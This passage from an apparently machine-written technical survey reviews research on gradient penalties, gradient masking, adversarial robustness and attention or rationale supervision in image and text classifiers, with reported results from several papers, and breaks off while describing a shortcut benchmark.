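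Random noise does much less harm than FGSM because its effects on different pixels mostly cancel. If all $n$ gradient entries have the same size, noise with standard deviation $\varepsilon$ typically changes the loss by $\sqrt{n}$ times the effect of changing one pixel value by $\varepsilon$, whereas FGSM changes it by $n$ times that effect. For a 224 by 224 colour photograph, which has 150,528 values, FGSM changes the loss about 388 times as much as noise does, so a model that is robust to noise can still be easy to attack.

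Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019), in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, use the same approximation to estimate the smallest limit at which an attack can change the prediction from the correct class $y$ to another class $j$:

$$\varepsilon^{*} = \frac{z_y - z_j}{\lVert\nabla_x z_y - \nabla_x z_j\rVert_1}.$$

If the gap between the logits is 3 and the L1 norm of its gradient with respect to the input is 100, a change of 0.03 per pixel value is enough to change the prediction. Halving the logits halves both the gap and the norm, so the model is exactly as easy to fool. Doubling them doesn't make the model more robust either, but with two classes it reduces the norm of the loss gradient from 4.7 to 0.5, because the softmax saturates. A penalty on the loss gradient can therefore fall by 90% with no gain in robustness.

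Curvature can also make the estimate wrong. The toy network with a step-shaped response to the corners has no gradient there, yet recolouring one corner reverses its prediction. A larger $\varepsilon$ lets an attacker change the input more, which makes such a step easier to reach.

Shafahi and colleagues compared the formula's predictions with measured robust accuracy for adversarially trained networks, which learn from attacked inputs. On CIFAR-10, with attacks limited to 8/255 (3%) of the pixel range, the predicted accuracy was 55.0% and the measured accuracy was 56.2%. On the MNIST handwritten digits, with attacks limited to 30% of the range, the predicted accuracy was 56.7% and the measured accuracy was 95.3%. The approximation underestimated robustness on MNIST, but it would overestimate robustness if the network's response were step-shaped.

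### Early gains and gradient masking

Ross and Doshi-Velez tested double backpropagation as a defence in 2017, using small networks and greyscale images of digits and letters. They generated FGSM examples against each network and tried them on all the others. At large perturbation sizes $\varepsilon$, the gradient-penalised networks resisted other networks' examples better than adversarially trained ones did, but they still seemed vulnerable to white-box attacks, which use the target model's own gradients. Ross and Doshi-Velez had also chosen the penalty strength $\lambda$ for accuracy on examples made against other models, so the reported gains mainly concern these easier attacks.

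The penalised networks' input gradients also looked smoother and easier to interpret, though Ross and Doshi-Velez made no quantitative claim about this. In a pilot study, they showed 11 people images of digits that an attack had altered until the network misread them. On MNIST, participants agreed with the network's new answer for 16.4% of the images made against a penalised network and 2.0% of those made against an ordinary one. For house numbers, the figures were 46.3% and 40.0%. Attacks on the penalised network more often had to make the image resemble the other digit. The study was small, and the difference between the networks in how often people found the mistakes unreasonable was not quite significant ($p = 0.07$ for MNIST and 0.08 for house numbers).

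Defensive distillation, one of the defences used for comparison, can make a network appear more robust than it is. It divides the network's logits by 50 during training but not afterwards. The full-size logits then saturate the softmax, and on most MNIST images the loss gradient became so small that the computer rounded it to zero. FGSM left those images unchanged, so the network appeared robust, even though adversarial examples made against other networks still fooled it.

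In gradient masking, gradient-based attacks fail although the model is still easy to fool. Large logits can cause this through rounding alone. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic with two classes, the probability of the correct class rounds to exactly 1 once its logit exceeds the other by about 17. The computed error $p-y$ is then zero, and so is the loss gradient.

Small logits can cause masking in another way. FGSM uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so shrinking all the gradients equally doesn't hinder it. But small irregularities in a network's response may not shrink along with the overall slope. If the logits hardly differ between classes, these irregularities can determine the gradient's direction, and an attack that follows it may get stuck on a small bump in the loss.

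Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, found many such bumps in networks trained with two cheap defences. Logit squeezing penalises large logits, and clean logit pairing penalises differences between the logits of different training images. The usual test was projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small FGSM steps from a random starting point and stays within the limit. Mosbach and colleagues used larger steps, more of them, and up to 10,000 starting points per image. On MNIST, with a limit of 30% of the pixel range, robust accuracy was:

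| Training | 40 small steps, one start | 200 large steps, one start | 200 large steps, 10,000 starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |

An attack that estimates gradients from the model's outputs alone also missed most of the weakness. When run once from a single starting point, it left logit squeezing with 54.1% robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, stronger attacks lowered logit squeezing's robust accuracy from 27.0% to 1.7%.

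Shafahi and colleagues proposed logit squeezing, combined with random noise during training, as a possible replacement for adversarial training. Their MNIST network was 72.4% accurate against 40 steps of PGD. Mosbach and colleagues measured 70.6% with nearly the same settings, but that accuracy collapsed when they strengthened the attack, and the 72.4% probably would too. Shafahi and colleagues also found that squeezing without noise gave a robust accuracy of 0%, as we would expect from the formula for $\varepsilon^*$ if squeezing only rescales the logits.

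Although these defences don't act on explanations, a gradient penalty can also shrink the logits. A developer who sees robust accuracy rise after adding one therefore needs to rule out the same illusion of robustness.

### Gradient-norm training on ImageNet

The best evidence that gradient penalties can give real robustness comes from Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*. They trained a vision transformer on ImageNet photographs with the loss

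$$0.8\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + 1.2\,\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\,\lVert\nabla_x\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}\rVert_1,$$

where $\varepsilon = 4/255$ and $\sigma$ converts it to the units of the network's input. If both weights were 1, this would be the first-order estimate of the loss under the worst attack. The method therefore approximates adversarial training without generating any attacks.

They tested it with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that uses several different losses and includes one attack that needs no gradients:

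| Training | Unaltered images | Limit 1/255 | Limit 2/255 | Limit 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.8% | 72.0% | 66.2% | 51.6% |
| Adversarial training | 77.2% | 72.5% | 67.4% | 56.1% |

At the standard limit of 4/255, models trained with the penalty reached about 52% robust accuracy, compared with 56% for adversarial training. Training with the penalty took roughly 60% of the computing time (1.85 seconds per batch instead of 2.94). On CIFAR-10, with a limit of 8/255, robust accuracy was 39.6% with the penalty and 42.1% with adversarial training.

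Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also ran several checks for gradient masking. Doubling the number of steps in most of the attacks made only 0.02% more of them succeed, so the attacks had apparently not stopped early. Attack examples copied from the adversarially trained model reduced the penalised model's accuracy to 63.6%, while those computed from its own gradients reduced it to 54%. If the gradients had been masked, the copied examples would probably have been more effective. Accuracy also fell smoothly to zero as $\varepsilon$ grew, as it should when an attack can change the image completely.

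Earlier researchers had found gradient penalties much less effective than adversarial training, and the activation function seems to be a large part of the reason. The common ReLU function replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so its slope jumps at zero. Training with a gradient penalty requires differentiating the network's slope, and gradient descent may fail to lower the penalty because of these jumps. GELU is similar to ReLU, but its slope changes smoothly. In a smaller convolutional network trained with the penalty, replacing ReLU with GELU raised robust accuracy from 6.8% to 30.0%, and accuracy on unaltered images from 16.9% to 60.3%. With adversarial training, the same change raised robust accuracy only from 31.6% to 32.6%. A low initial learning rate and an optimiser that adapts its step size were also important.

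Curvature probably explains much of the remaining gap between the gradient penalty and adversarial training. On unaltered images, the two transformers had equally small gradients and almost the same curvature. But as Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues moved the images in the direction of an attack, the gradient and curvature rose faster in the penalised model, which was trained only on unaltered images. This fits the table, where the gap grows from 0.4 percentage points at a limit of 1/255 to 4.5 at 4/255.

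The resulting robustness should also extend to weak noise, because a model that withstands every change of up to 4/255 per pixel value also withstands random noise within that limit.

#### Robustness from the pattern of the gradient

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also trained a model to make its input gradients resemble the edges in the image, without penalizing the size of the gradients. The loss used the cosine between the gradient of a likely class's logit and a map of the edges, so rescaling the logits could not lower the loss. Robust accuracy at 4/255 rose from zero to 35.0%, with 76.8% accuracy on unaltered images. This is strong evidence that penalizing the appearance of an explanation can make a model more robust.

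*On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) offers a possible reason why robustness and interpretable saliency maps are linked. It measures how well an image aligns with its saliency map and relates this to robustness. In a linear model with score $w\cdot x$, the saliency map is $w$, and the smallest change that brings the score to zero has length $|w\cdot x|/\lVert w\rVert$. This is also how far the image extends in the direction of the map. The connection is exact only for linear models, and in experiments it was stronger in networks that were closer to linear.

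Robustness depended heavily on the exact form of the penalty. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues aligned the absolute value of the gradient with the edges, training lowered the loss but the model did not become robust. The gradient had the right size at each pixel, but its sign flipped rapidly from one pixel to the next. A saliency map would not have revealed this, because it normally displays only the absolute value.

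### Features specific to other classes

Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density*, argue that gradient penalties leave some unreliable features in place. Like Srinivas and Fleuret, they treat each logit $z_i$ as a measure of how typical an image is of class $i$. Penalising the gradient of $z_i$ makes that logit vary more smoothly, but the others can still respond sharply. A feature that affects only those logits escapes the penalty. Yang and colleagues instead penalise

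$$\nabla_x \log\sum_i e^{z_i} = \sum_i p_i\,\nabla_x z_i,$$

which averages the gradients of all the logits, weighted by their probabilities.

They tested this on images that pair a handwritten digit with an irrelevant symbol, placed at random above or below it. They used integrated gradients to measure how much attribution fell on the symbol, which they call leakage, and attacked each network with 20 steps of PGD:

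| Training | Leakage | Robust accuracy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.66 | 0.0% | 99.1% |
| Input-gradient penalty | 3.46 | 21.1% | 94.6% |
| Penalty of Yang and colleagues | 2.26 | 29.4% | 93.1% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 2.31 | 28.1% | 99.0% |

The ordinary gradient penalty made the network harder to attack but barely reduced the leakage, so robustness to small changes is not evidence that a model ignores irrelevant features. On photographs with shortcuts, the same penalty helped on one dataset and hurt on another.

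The theoretical argument has two weaknesses. First, it analyses a penalty on the logit of one class, whereas double backpropagation and the ImageNet method penalise the loss gradient, which depends on differences between classes. Second, a network can also reduce the alternative penalty to zero without changing its predictions. If it subtracts $\log\sum_i e^{z_i}$ from every logit, the exponentials always add up to 1 and the penalty disappears. Since a low penalty doesn't guarantee low leakage, the lower leakage must come from how training responds to the penalty in practice. Smaller logits may also contribute, because the leakage measure isn't divided by the total attribution.

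### Adversarial training can destabilise explanations

Training for robustness can also have side effects on explanations. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) compared ordinary and adversarial training of convolutional networks on the image datasets Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and ImageNette (a ten-class subset of ImageNet). They kept the other training settings the same. For each dataset, they evaluated saliency maps on 1,000 test images that every version of the network classified correctly.

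Adversarial training made the maps sparser, and it made them change less when noise altered the image without altering the prediction. But it worsened relative output stability, which compares the change in the map with the change in the logits:

$$\max_{x'}\ \frac{\big\lVert\,(\phi(x)-\phi(x'))/\phi(x)\,\big\rVert}{\max\big(\lVert z(x)-z(x')\rVert,\ \epsilon_{\min}\big)}.$$

Here $\phi$ is the saliency map, $x'$ ranges over nearby images with the same predicted class, and $\epsilon_{\min}$ prevents division by zero. A high score means the map can change a lot while the logits hardly change.

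The proposed repair adds a smoothing block near the start of the network. The block blurs each feature map (the grid of activations from one filter), mixes the blurred maps, and adds the result to the originals. These are the results for plain gradient maps:

| Dataset | Measure | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Sparsity (Gini) | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
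| | Output instability | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | Sparsity (Gini) | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| | Output instability | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| ImageNette | Sparsity (Gini) | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| | Output instability | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

Smoothing reversed 65% of the increase in instability on Fashion-MNIST and 79% on ImageNette, but only 5% on CIFAR-10. With integrated gradients, it reversed about half of the increase on CIFAR-10. Smoothing changed robust accuracy by about one percentage point or less on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. On ImageNette, robust accuracy rose from 12.2% to 13.5%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell from 70.8% to 66.6%.

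Smaller logits could explain some of the trade-off. The numerator is a relative change, so rescaling the logits doesn't affect it, but halving them halves the denominator and doubles the score. Shafahi and colleagues found that adversarial training does shrink the logits. It is also meant to make them less sensitive to small changes in the image, which lowers the denominator further. The maps could therefore get a worse score without changing any more than before. Bhusal and colleagues report only the ratio, so their results can't distinguish this effect from a real loss of stability.

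They also asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision to rate maps from each kind of network on a five-point scale. When asked whether a map gave enough information to understand the decision, the students gave average ratings of 2.08 for ordinary training, 2.99 for adversarial training and 3.33 for adversarial training with smoothing. Their average ratings for trust in the classification were 2.02, 3.08 and 3.14. These ratings measure how convincing the maps are, which is closer to plausibility than to fidelity. In a separate test that removed the highlighted pixels, smoothing helped the plain gradient maps but slightly hurt integrated gradients on two of the datasets.

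A developer can also penalise unstable saliency maps directly. *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (2019) describes a penalty on the squared difference between the maps of an image and an attacked copy. The penalty made the maps much more stable with little effect on accuracy. But the difference isn't normalised, so smaller logits would also lower the penalty.

### Saliency-guided training under attack

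Ismail and colleagues' saliency-guided training might also help against attacks, since it makes predictions depend less on low-gradient pixels. Guesmi, Aswani and Shafique (2024) tested this on MNIST and CIFAR-10 in *Exploring the Interplay of Interpretability and Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*. On MNIST, under FGSM attacks limited to 25% of the pixel range, accuracy was 27.9% with ordinary training and 51.8% with saliency-guided training. Under PGD attacks limited to 20%, it rose from 16.4% to 49.1%. On CIFAR-10, the gain under FGSM was more than 20 percentage points at a limit of 2.5%. Guesmi and colleagues note that Karkehabadi and colleagues earlier reached the opposite conclusion.

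All three of their attacks follow the model's own gradients, so the results can't rule out gradient masking. The comparison with adversarial training is also weak, because they trained that model only on one-step FGSM attacks and it scored 8.3% under PGD, worse than the model with no defence. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues saw the same problem on ImageNet, where a model trained on FGSM examples reached 52% against FGSM but less than 10% against PGD. Mosbach and colleagues found that adversarial training with PGD kept 88% accuracy on MNIST under a much stronger attack and a higher perturbation limit, though they used a different network.

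Combining the two kinds of training gave mixed results. *Saliency Guided Adversarial Training for Learning Generalizable Features* (2022) proposes a method for medical images that masks low-gradient features and then attacks the masked image. In the MNIST test under PGD, it scored 49.0%, no better than saliency-guided training alone. Guesmi and colleagues reversed the order, attacking the image before masking it, and reached 55.7%. *On Saliency Maps and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) reports gains from using saliency maps to imitate adversarial training, and finer maps gave larger gains. But that method trains on perturbed images, so its results aren't evidence that cleaner maps alone make a model robust.

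A related experiment shows that gradient-based tests can be very misleading when training uses attributions to alter images. Zhang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Uncertainty Principle*, replaced the pixels with the largest product of input and gradient, whereas saliency-guided training replaces those with the smallest gradients. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations limited to 8/255, their convolutional network kept 77% accuracy under two attacks that maximise cross-entropy, but only 1.3% under an attack that uses a ratio of logit differences. Adding a penalty on the spread of the logits and a consistency term raised the latter to 43.3%, but lowered accuracy under one of the cross-entropy attacks to 36.9%. Because an attacker can choose the attack, the relevant figure is the lowest one, 36.9%, which is still below the 42.3% that adversarial training scored in its worst case.

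### Which gains survive stronger attacks

Gradient penalties can make a model much more robust, even against strong attacks, if they cover the whole input and the network has smooth activation functions. The gain on ImageNet persists under strong attacks, and so does the smaller gain from aligning gradients with edges. The gains from logit squeezing and clean logit pairing disappear under such attacks. For the 2017 results and saliency-guided training, the published attacks are too weak to show whether the models would withstand stronger ones.

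The ImageNet result doesn't apply to every penalty that shapes explanations. A penalty like the one in *Right for the Right Reasons* acts only on the pixels that an annotator marked as irrelevant, so an attacker can still use all the others. A sparsity penalty that concentrates the same total absolute gradient on fewer pixels doesn't reduce the first-order damage from an attack, because that damage depends on the total.

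## Attention supervision and the layers it does not reach

Attention supervision often leaves a similar gap, because it acts on a single layer while a transformer combines information from different words in every layer.

### Why one layer's attention is a partial view

After a transformer's first layer, the vector at each word's position contains information about the surrounding words. By the last layer, every position may hold information about the whole text. The last layer's attention weights show which positions the classification token draws information from, but not which words that information came from.

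Suppose a two-layer model reads the text "hate !" and has learned to use the exclamation mark as a shortcut. In the first layer, the classification token and "hate" both put all their attention on the exclamation mark. In the second layer, the classification token puts all its attention on "hate". If an annotator marked "hate", the top layer's attention matches the annotation perfectly, even though the model is relying on the exclamation mark.

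Attention rollout, an attribution method that follows attention through every layer, gives a different result. It treats each token's new representation as half the old one and half the attention-weighted average, so a layer with attention matrix $A$ contributes

$$A_R = 0.5\,A + 0.5\,I,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. It then multiplies the matrices of all the layers. After the first layer, the position of "hate" is half "hate" and half exclamation mark, and the classification token is half itself and half exclamation mark. The second layer averages the two positions. The final representation is therefore 50% exclamation mark, 25% "hate" and 25% classification token. Even this is only an approximation, because rollout ignores the content of the vectors, and the classifier might use nothing but the exclamation mark's share.

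Supervising the top layer can still change the lower layers, since their output determines the top layer's attention weights. But the loss doesn't depend on where the lower layers got their information. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, compare this with a penalty on rollout. Rollout at layer $l$ depends on rollout at the layer below:

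$$a_l = \rho(h^l, h^{l-1};\, a_{l-1}),$$

where $h^l$ stands for the representations at layer $l$ and $\rho$ for one step of the calculation. The training gradient therefore contains a term for $a_{l-1}$, which contains one for $a_{l-2}$, and so on down to the input. Top-layer attention has no such chain.

Some newer designs have the same limitation. *Less Is Moral*, a 2026 paper on detecting moral themes in text, describes a classifier that combines the final token vectors using a mixture of its own attention and a predicted human rationale. Words outside the rationale get less weight, but the vectors of words inside it can already contain information from those outside words.

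### Guiding the top layer of a sentiment classifier

Ferreira and colleagues trained BigBird-RoBERTa, a transformer built for long texts, to classify short extracts from film reviews as positive or negative. The training set, SST-2, has 6,920 extracts, and its human rationales come from people's ratings of individual phrases. They trained the model with 15 random seeds for each kind of guidance and compared the results with a matched baseline.

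The guided attribution was top-layer attention, rollout, or input × gradient, which multiplies each input value by its gradient. Two other methods, ALTI and DecompX, were used only for analysis. ALTI follows attention through all the layers, like rollout, but also accounts for the content of the vectors. DecompX splits each representation into contributions from the input tokens and carries them through the entire network, though only one version includes the final classification head.

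Plausibility here is the probability that a randomly chosen word inside the rationale gets a higher attribution than a randomly chosen word outside it, so random attributions would score 50%. Guiding top-layer attention raised the plausibility of that attention from 35.6%, which is worse than chance, to 78.6%. Rollout stayed at 27.9%, input × gradient went from 50.7% to 50.6%, and DecompX with the classification head went from 58.5% to 58.4%.

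ALTI rose from 59.0% to 64.5%. Its calculation includes the top layer's attention, so it could rise a little even if the lower layers stayed the same, but rollout also includes that layer and didn't change. Ferreira and colleagues measured the plausibility of attention layer by layer and found that only the top layer had changed. They also found that, by every unguided method, a guided model and an unguided one agreed on how to rank the words in a text about as well as two unguided models with different seeds did.

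This is good evidence that the model reduced the penalty without relying much more on the marked words. The evidence is indirect because these comparisons use attributions rather than removing words to see how the output changes. Ferreira and colleagues did run a removal test on the baseline to check the attribution methods, and DecompX and ALTI were the best at identifying the words that affected the prediction.

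Guidance still had the side effect of raising the average F1 score on Movies, a set of full-length film reviews, from 91.0% to 93.1%. Much of the gain came from fewer bad runs, and the standard deviation across seeds fell from 4.4 to 2.4 points. If the model's reliance on the marked words hardly changed, greater reliance on them can't explain the improvement.

Hate-speech detection shows a similar gap between plausibility and faithfulness. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025) supervised one of BERT's 144 attention heads. Their main plausibility score, which counts explanations that overlap substantially with a human rationale, was 0.02 without supervision and 0.54 with it. Removing the highlighted words lowered the model's confidence by 0.417, compared with 0.447 for a published BERT model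 without attention supervision, so by this test the explanations were no more faithful. The supervised model did better on a second test, which keeps only the highlighted words. Neither test compared it with the study's own unsupervised model, so small differences could come from other details of training.

### Forcing the whole model to agree with the rationale

Guidance through rollout or input × gradient ought to be harder to satisfy superficially, since both depend on every layer. With an ordinary penalty, however, training hardly satisfied it. Guiding rollout raised rollout's plausibility only from 27.9% to 28.7%. Ferreira and colleagues chose $\lambda$ by classification loss, which favours settings where the penalty doesn't interfere with the task.

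To find out how low the explanation loss could go, they trained models on that loss alone. For rollout it reached 0.032, whereas ordinary guidance had left it at 0.064. For top-layer attention the two values were closer, at 0.030 and 0.040. They then trained new classifiers under a constraint that kept the explanation loss close to the lowest value they had reached. The table gives the plausibility of DecompX with the classification head on SST-2, followed by F1 scores on three test sets:

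| Guided attribution | Explanation loss | DecompX plausibility | SST-2 | Movies | Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not used | 58.5% | 94.4% | 91.0% | 94.4% |
| Top-layer attention | Ordinary penalty | 58.4% | 94.3% | 93.1% | 95.1% |
| Top-layer attention | Forced low | 57.6% | 94.5% | 90.6% | 94.5% |
| Rollout | Ordinary penalty | 58.6% | 94.1% | 92.7% | 94.8% |
| Rollout | Forced low | 76.9% | 91.1% | 89.6% | 92.4% |
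| Input × gradient | Ordinary penalty | 58.0% | 94.1% | 91.1% | 94.7% |
| Input × gradient | Forced low | 61.3% | 91.6% | 75.8% | 89.0% |

Forcing the top layer to match the rationale raised its plausibility to 87.6% with almost no loss of accuracy, but DecompX still didn't improve. Forcing rollout to match changed every attribution method, including the unguided ones. ALTI's plausibility, for example, rose from 59.0% to 87.9%. In this case the model apparently came to rely more on the marked words, and its F1 score fell by about one to three points on every test set.

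The much larger fall on Movies, from 91.0% to 75.8%, varied widely across seeds, with a standard deviation of 15.1 points. Some runs failed badly while others lost much less. The plausibility of input × gradient on those reviews rose only from 58.1% to 61.6%. The training extracts average about 25 tokens and the Movies reviews 786, so what the model learned from short texts may have transferred poorly.

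In *What to Learn, and How*, Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021) found a reason why matching human rationales closely might reduce accuracy. On MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset, a BERT model was right 68% of the time when it saw the full text and 74% when it saw only the human rationale. But about a quarter of the examples it got wrong with the rationale were ones it got right with the full text. Leaving marked words out of the rationale also reduced accuracy much more than adding the same number of unmarked words. A penalty that treats omissions and additions alike, and every rationale as equally useful, therefore suits the task poorly.

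Ferreira and colleagues found no relation across their models between plausibility and accuracy on unfamiliar data. This held for both kinds of text they used to measure plausibility. They studied only one architecture and one task, so the drawbacks of whole-model guidance could be different for others.

### Supervising attention on random words

If greater reliance on the marked words doesn't explain the gains in accuracy, the content of the rationale might not matter much. Herrewijnen and colleagues tested this with their random-token control, which used as many words from each text as the annotator had marked. They trained BERT and a later model, DeBERTa, on sentiment, hate speech and stance detection, using 100, 200 and about 500 examples, as well as the full training sets.

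Supervising attention with random words often helped about as much as using human rationales. Without attention supervision, BERT's F1 score after training on 500 film reviews was 0.74, averaged over three seeds.

| Attention loss | Human rationales | Random words |
|---|---|---|
| Attention mass | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| KL divergence | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Mean absolute error | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Mean squared error | 0.92 | 0.80 |
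| Order loss | 0.89 | 0.85 |

The averages are 0.89 with human rationales and 0.87 with random words, compared with 0.74 without supervision, so the rationales' content accounts for little of the gain. With all 1,472 training reviews, the model without supervision already scored 0.92, and neither kind of supervision made much difference. A penalty that spread attention evenly over the text scored 0.73 on 500 reviews, about the same as no supervision.

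Some of the gains over the unsupervised model may come from tuning. Herrewijnen and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each loss. They tested BERT with 100 examples from SST, a dataset of short film-review extracts. Without attention supervision, the search gave a rate of $10^{-7}$, at which a model barely learns, and the F1 score was 0.55. With the attention mass loss, it gave $4\times10^{-5}$, and the F1 score was 0.72. The comparison between human and random targets doesn't have this problem because both used the same settings.

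Herrewijnen and colleagues computed SHAP explanations, which estimate Shapley values, to see whether the models used different words. With the full SST training set and the KL loss, the plausibility of BERT's attention rose from 49% to 83%, while the plausibility of its SHAP explanations fell from 64% to 61%. Across the experiments, the two plausibility scores were uncorrelated.

They suspected that attention supervision adds noise to training and so makes overfitting harder. To test this, they shuffled the labels so that a model could fit the training data only by memorising it. Without supervision, BERT began to overfit after about 100 training steps and DeBERTa after about 70. With supervision, neither model fitted the labels, and the curves looked much alike whether the supervision used human rationales or random words. The experiment shows that supervision slows memorisation, but not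 that this is why accuracy improved with real labels.

### A shortcut made of punctuation

Human rationales did better when Herrewijnen and colleagues planted a strong shortcut. They took 500 film reviews and changed the punctuation in 25%, 50% or 75% of them. In positive reviews, exclamation marks replaced all the full stops and question marks. In negative ones, question marks replaced the full stops and exclamation marks. They then tested the models on unmodified reviews and on reviews with the shortcut flipped, so that exclamation marks appeared in the negative ones. The table averages BERT's F1 scores over the same five losses:

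| Training reviews with shortcut | Test reviews | No supervision | Human rationales | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Unmodified | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| 25% | Flipped | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| 50% | Unmodified | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| 50% | Flipped | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| 75% | Unmodified | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| 75% | Flipped | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

On unmodified reviews, human rationales had a clear advantage only when the shortcut was in 75% of the training data. With squared error, the best loss in that case, the F1 score was 0.83 for human rationales, 0.57 for random words and 0.55 without supervision. The random words never included exclamation marks or question marks, so apparently attention had to be directed to words that carry the sentiment, not just away from the shortcut.

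The near-zero scores on flipped reviews show that even the supervised model used the punctuation whenever it was there. Suppose the difference between the logits is $aS + bT$, where $S$ is the evidence from punctuation and $T$ the evidence from words. On unmodified reviews $S$ is roughly zero, so a larger $b$ helps. On flipped reviews $S$ and $T$ conflict, and the punctuation determines the prediction as long as $a$ is much larger than $b$. Supervision seems to have increased $b$ without making $a$ small. But in a separate test with the shortcut in 50% of the reviews, stronger supervision with human rationales improved the flipped scores.

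DeBERTa was less susceptible and scored 0.88 on unmodified reviews without supervision, even at 75%. With absolute error, its score on flipped reviews rose from 0.05 to 0.37 with human rationales and to 0.20 with random words. But the standard deviation for human rationales was 0.24 over three seeds, so the difference between the two targets is uncertain.

This experiment also weakens the SHAP evidence. In the 75% case with squared error, BERT's score on unmodified reviews rose from 0.55 to 0.83, but the plausibility of its SHAP explanations rose only from 54% to 55%. Because plausibility barely changed when the model's behaviour changed that much, its stability on ordinary data is weak evidence that the model's reliance stayed the same. Ferreira and colleagues' evidence is stronger, because their constrained models show that DecompX explanations change when training changes the whole network.

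### Rationale models and inserted text

In a different design, one network selects part of the text as the rationale, and a second network, the classifier, makes its prediction from that part alone. In *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?*, Chen, He and colleagues (2022) tested whether training the selector on rationales makes such a model better at ignoring distracting text.

At test time they inserted a sentence that shares wording with the question but doesn't change the answer. For the claim "Jennifer Lopez was married", for example, they added "Jason Bourne was unmarried" to the passage. They used three datasets: FEVER (checking claims against Wikipedia), MultiRC and SQuAD (finding the answer to a question in a passage). For SQuAD, which has no human rationales, they used the sentence containing the answer. The table gives accuracy for FEVER and MultiRC and F1 for SQuAD, before and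 after the insertion:

| Model | FEVER | MultiRC | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selector without rationales | 87.8 → 82.6 | 65.4 → 63.6 | 77.1 → 56.5 |
| Selector trained on rationales | 90.2 → 81.4 | 68.7 → 63.7 | 86.5 → 56.5 |
| Full text without rationales | 90.7 → 77.9 | 70.7 → 63.0 | 87.2 → 59.1 |
| Full text trained on rationales | 91.9 → 77.1 | 71.5 → 64.0 | 87.0 → 57.3 |

Training the selector on rationales improved its scores on ordinary text, but the advantage disappeared when the distracting sentence was present. Rationales didn't make these models more robust. Their scores fell further partly because they started higher, so the larger drops don't show that rationales made the models much more fragile.

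The selector trained on rationales also picked the inserted sentence more often. On MultiRC it did so 58.7% of the time, versus 35.8% for the selector trained without them. This is probably because human rationales tend to share words with the question, so the selector learns to pick sentences with that overlap, and the inserted sentences were written to have it.

Training the selector to ignore inserted text worked better. Chen and colleagues added two random Wikipedia sentences to each training passage and penalised the selector for choosing them. Accuracy on FEVER under attack rose from 81.4% to 86.1% with human rationales and from 82.6% to 87.0% without them. The random sentences helped even though the attack used distractors written for each passage.

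### Generic regularisation or real guidance

One reading of these results is that attention supervision is a generic regulariser, like adding noise. This fits the success of random words, the slower memorisation and the larger gains on small training sets. It also fits the results of Ferreira and colleagues, whose models became more consistent on unfamiliar reviews while most of the models' attributions stayed the same.

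Noise alone can't explain why human rationales did so much better than random words when 75% of the training reviews contained the shortcut. The content of the rationales seems to guide the model towards better evidence there. This is possible even though attention in the top layer shows only part of what the model uses. To keep using the shortcut without being penalised, a model has to learn to carry it through the lower layers, and with only 500 examples it may learn more from the marked words in the meantime.

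The two readings are compatible. The penalty could slow overfitting on any dataset, while the choice of words matters mainly when the training data make the wrong evidence very easy to use. Neither of the two main studies tests this fully, since Ferreira and colleagues didn't plant a shortcut and Herrewijnen and colleagues didn't use DecompX.

A broader comparison partly supports the idea that guidance helps most where shortcuts fail. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) supervised the last layer's attention in four language models on 14 tasks. Average scores improved on only six to eight of the tasks, depending on the model. In one task, recognising whether a sentence contains an argument, models tend to learn the vocabulary of particular topics, such as the minimum wage. BERT's F1 score rose by 1% on topics from the training set and by 14% on new topics,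 where that vocabulary is less useful. But none of the other three models improved on new topics, and the study had no random-token control, so BERT's 14% gain could also come from generic regularisation.

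## Attribution training in image classifiers and the evidence they use

The text studies mostly had to infer what a model relies on from more attributions. With images, researchers can plant a shortcut in the training images, then show the trained model the object without the shortcut or the shortcut without the object. The model's accuracy on each directly measures what it uses. Such experiments can test whether a classifier also comes to rely more on the object when its saliency map moves onto it.

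### Three planted shortcuts

The 2026 benchmark by Dembinsky and colleagues compares several kinds of shortcut. They resized and rotated items of clothing from Fashion-MNIST and pasted them at random positions onto CIFAR-10 photographs. The model has to name the item, choosing from ten classes. One of three cues goes with the label:

- a coloured square in the top-left corner, similar to the markers and borders in some photographs of skin lesions;
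- the type of background, so that shoes, for example, might usually appear on pictures of ships;
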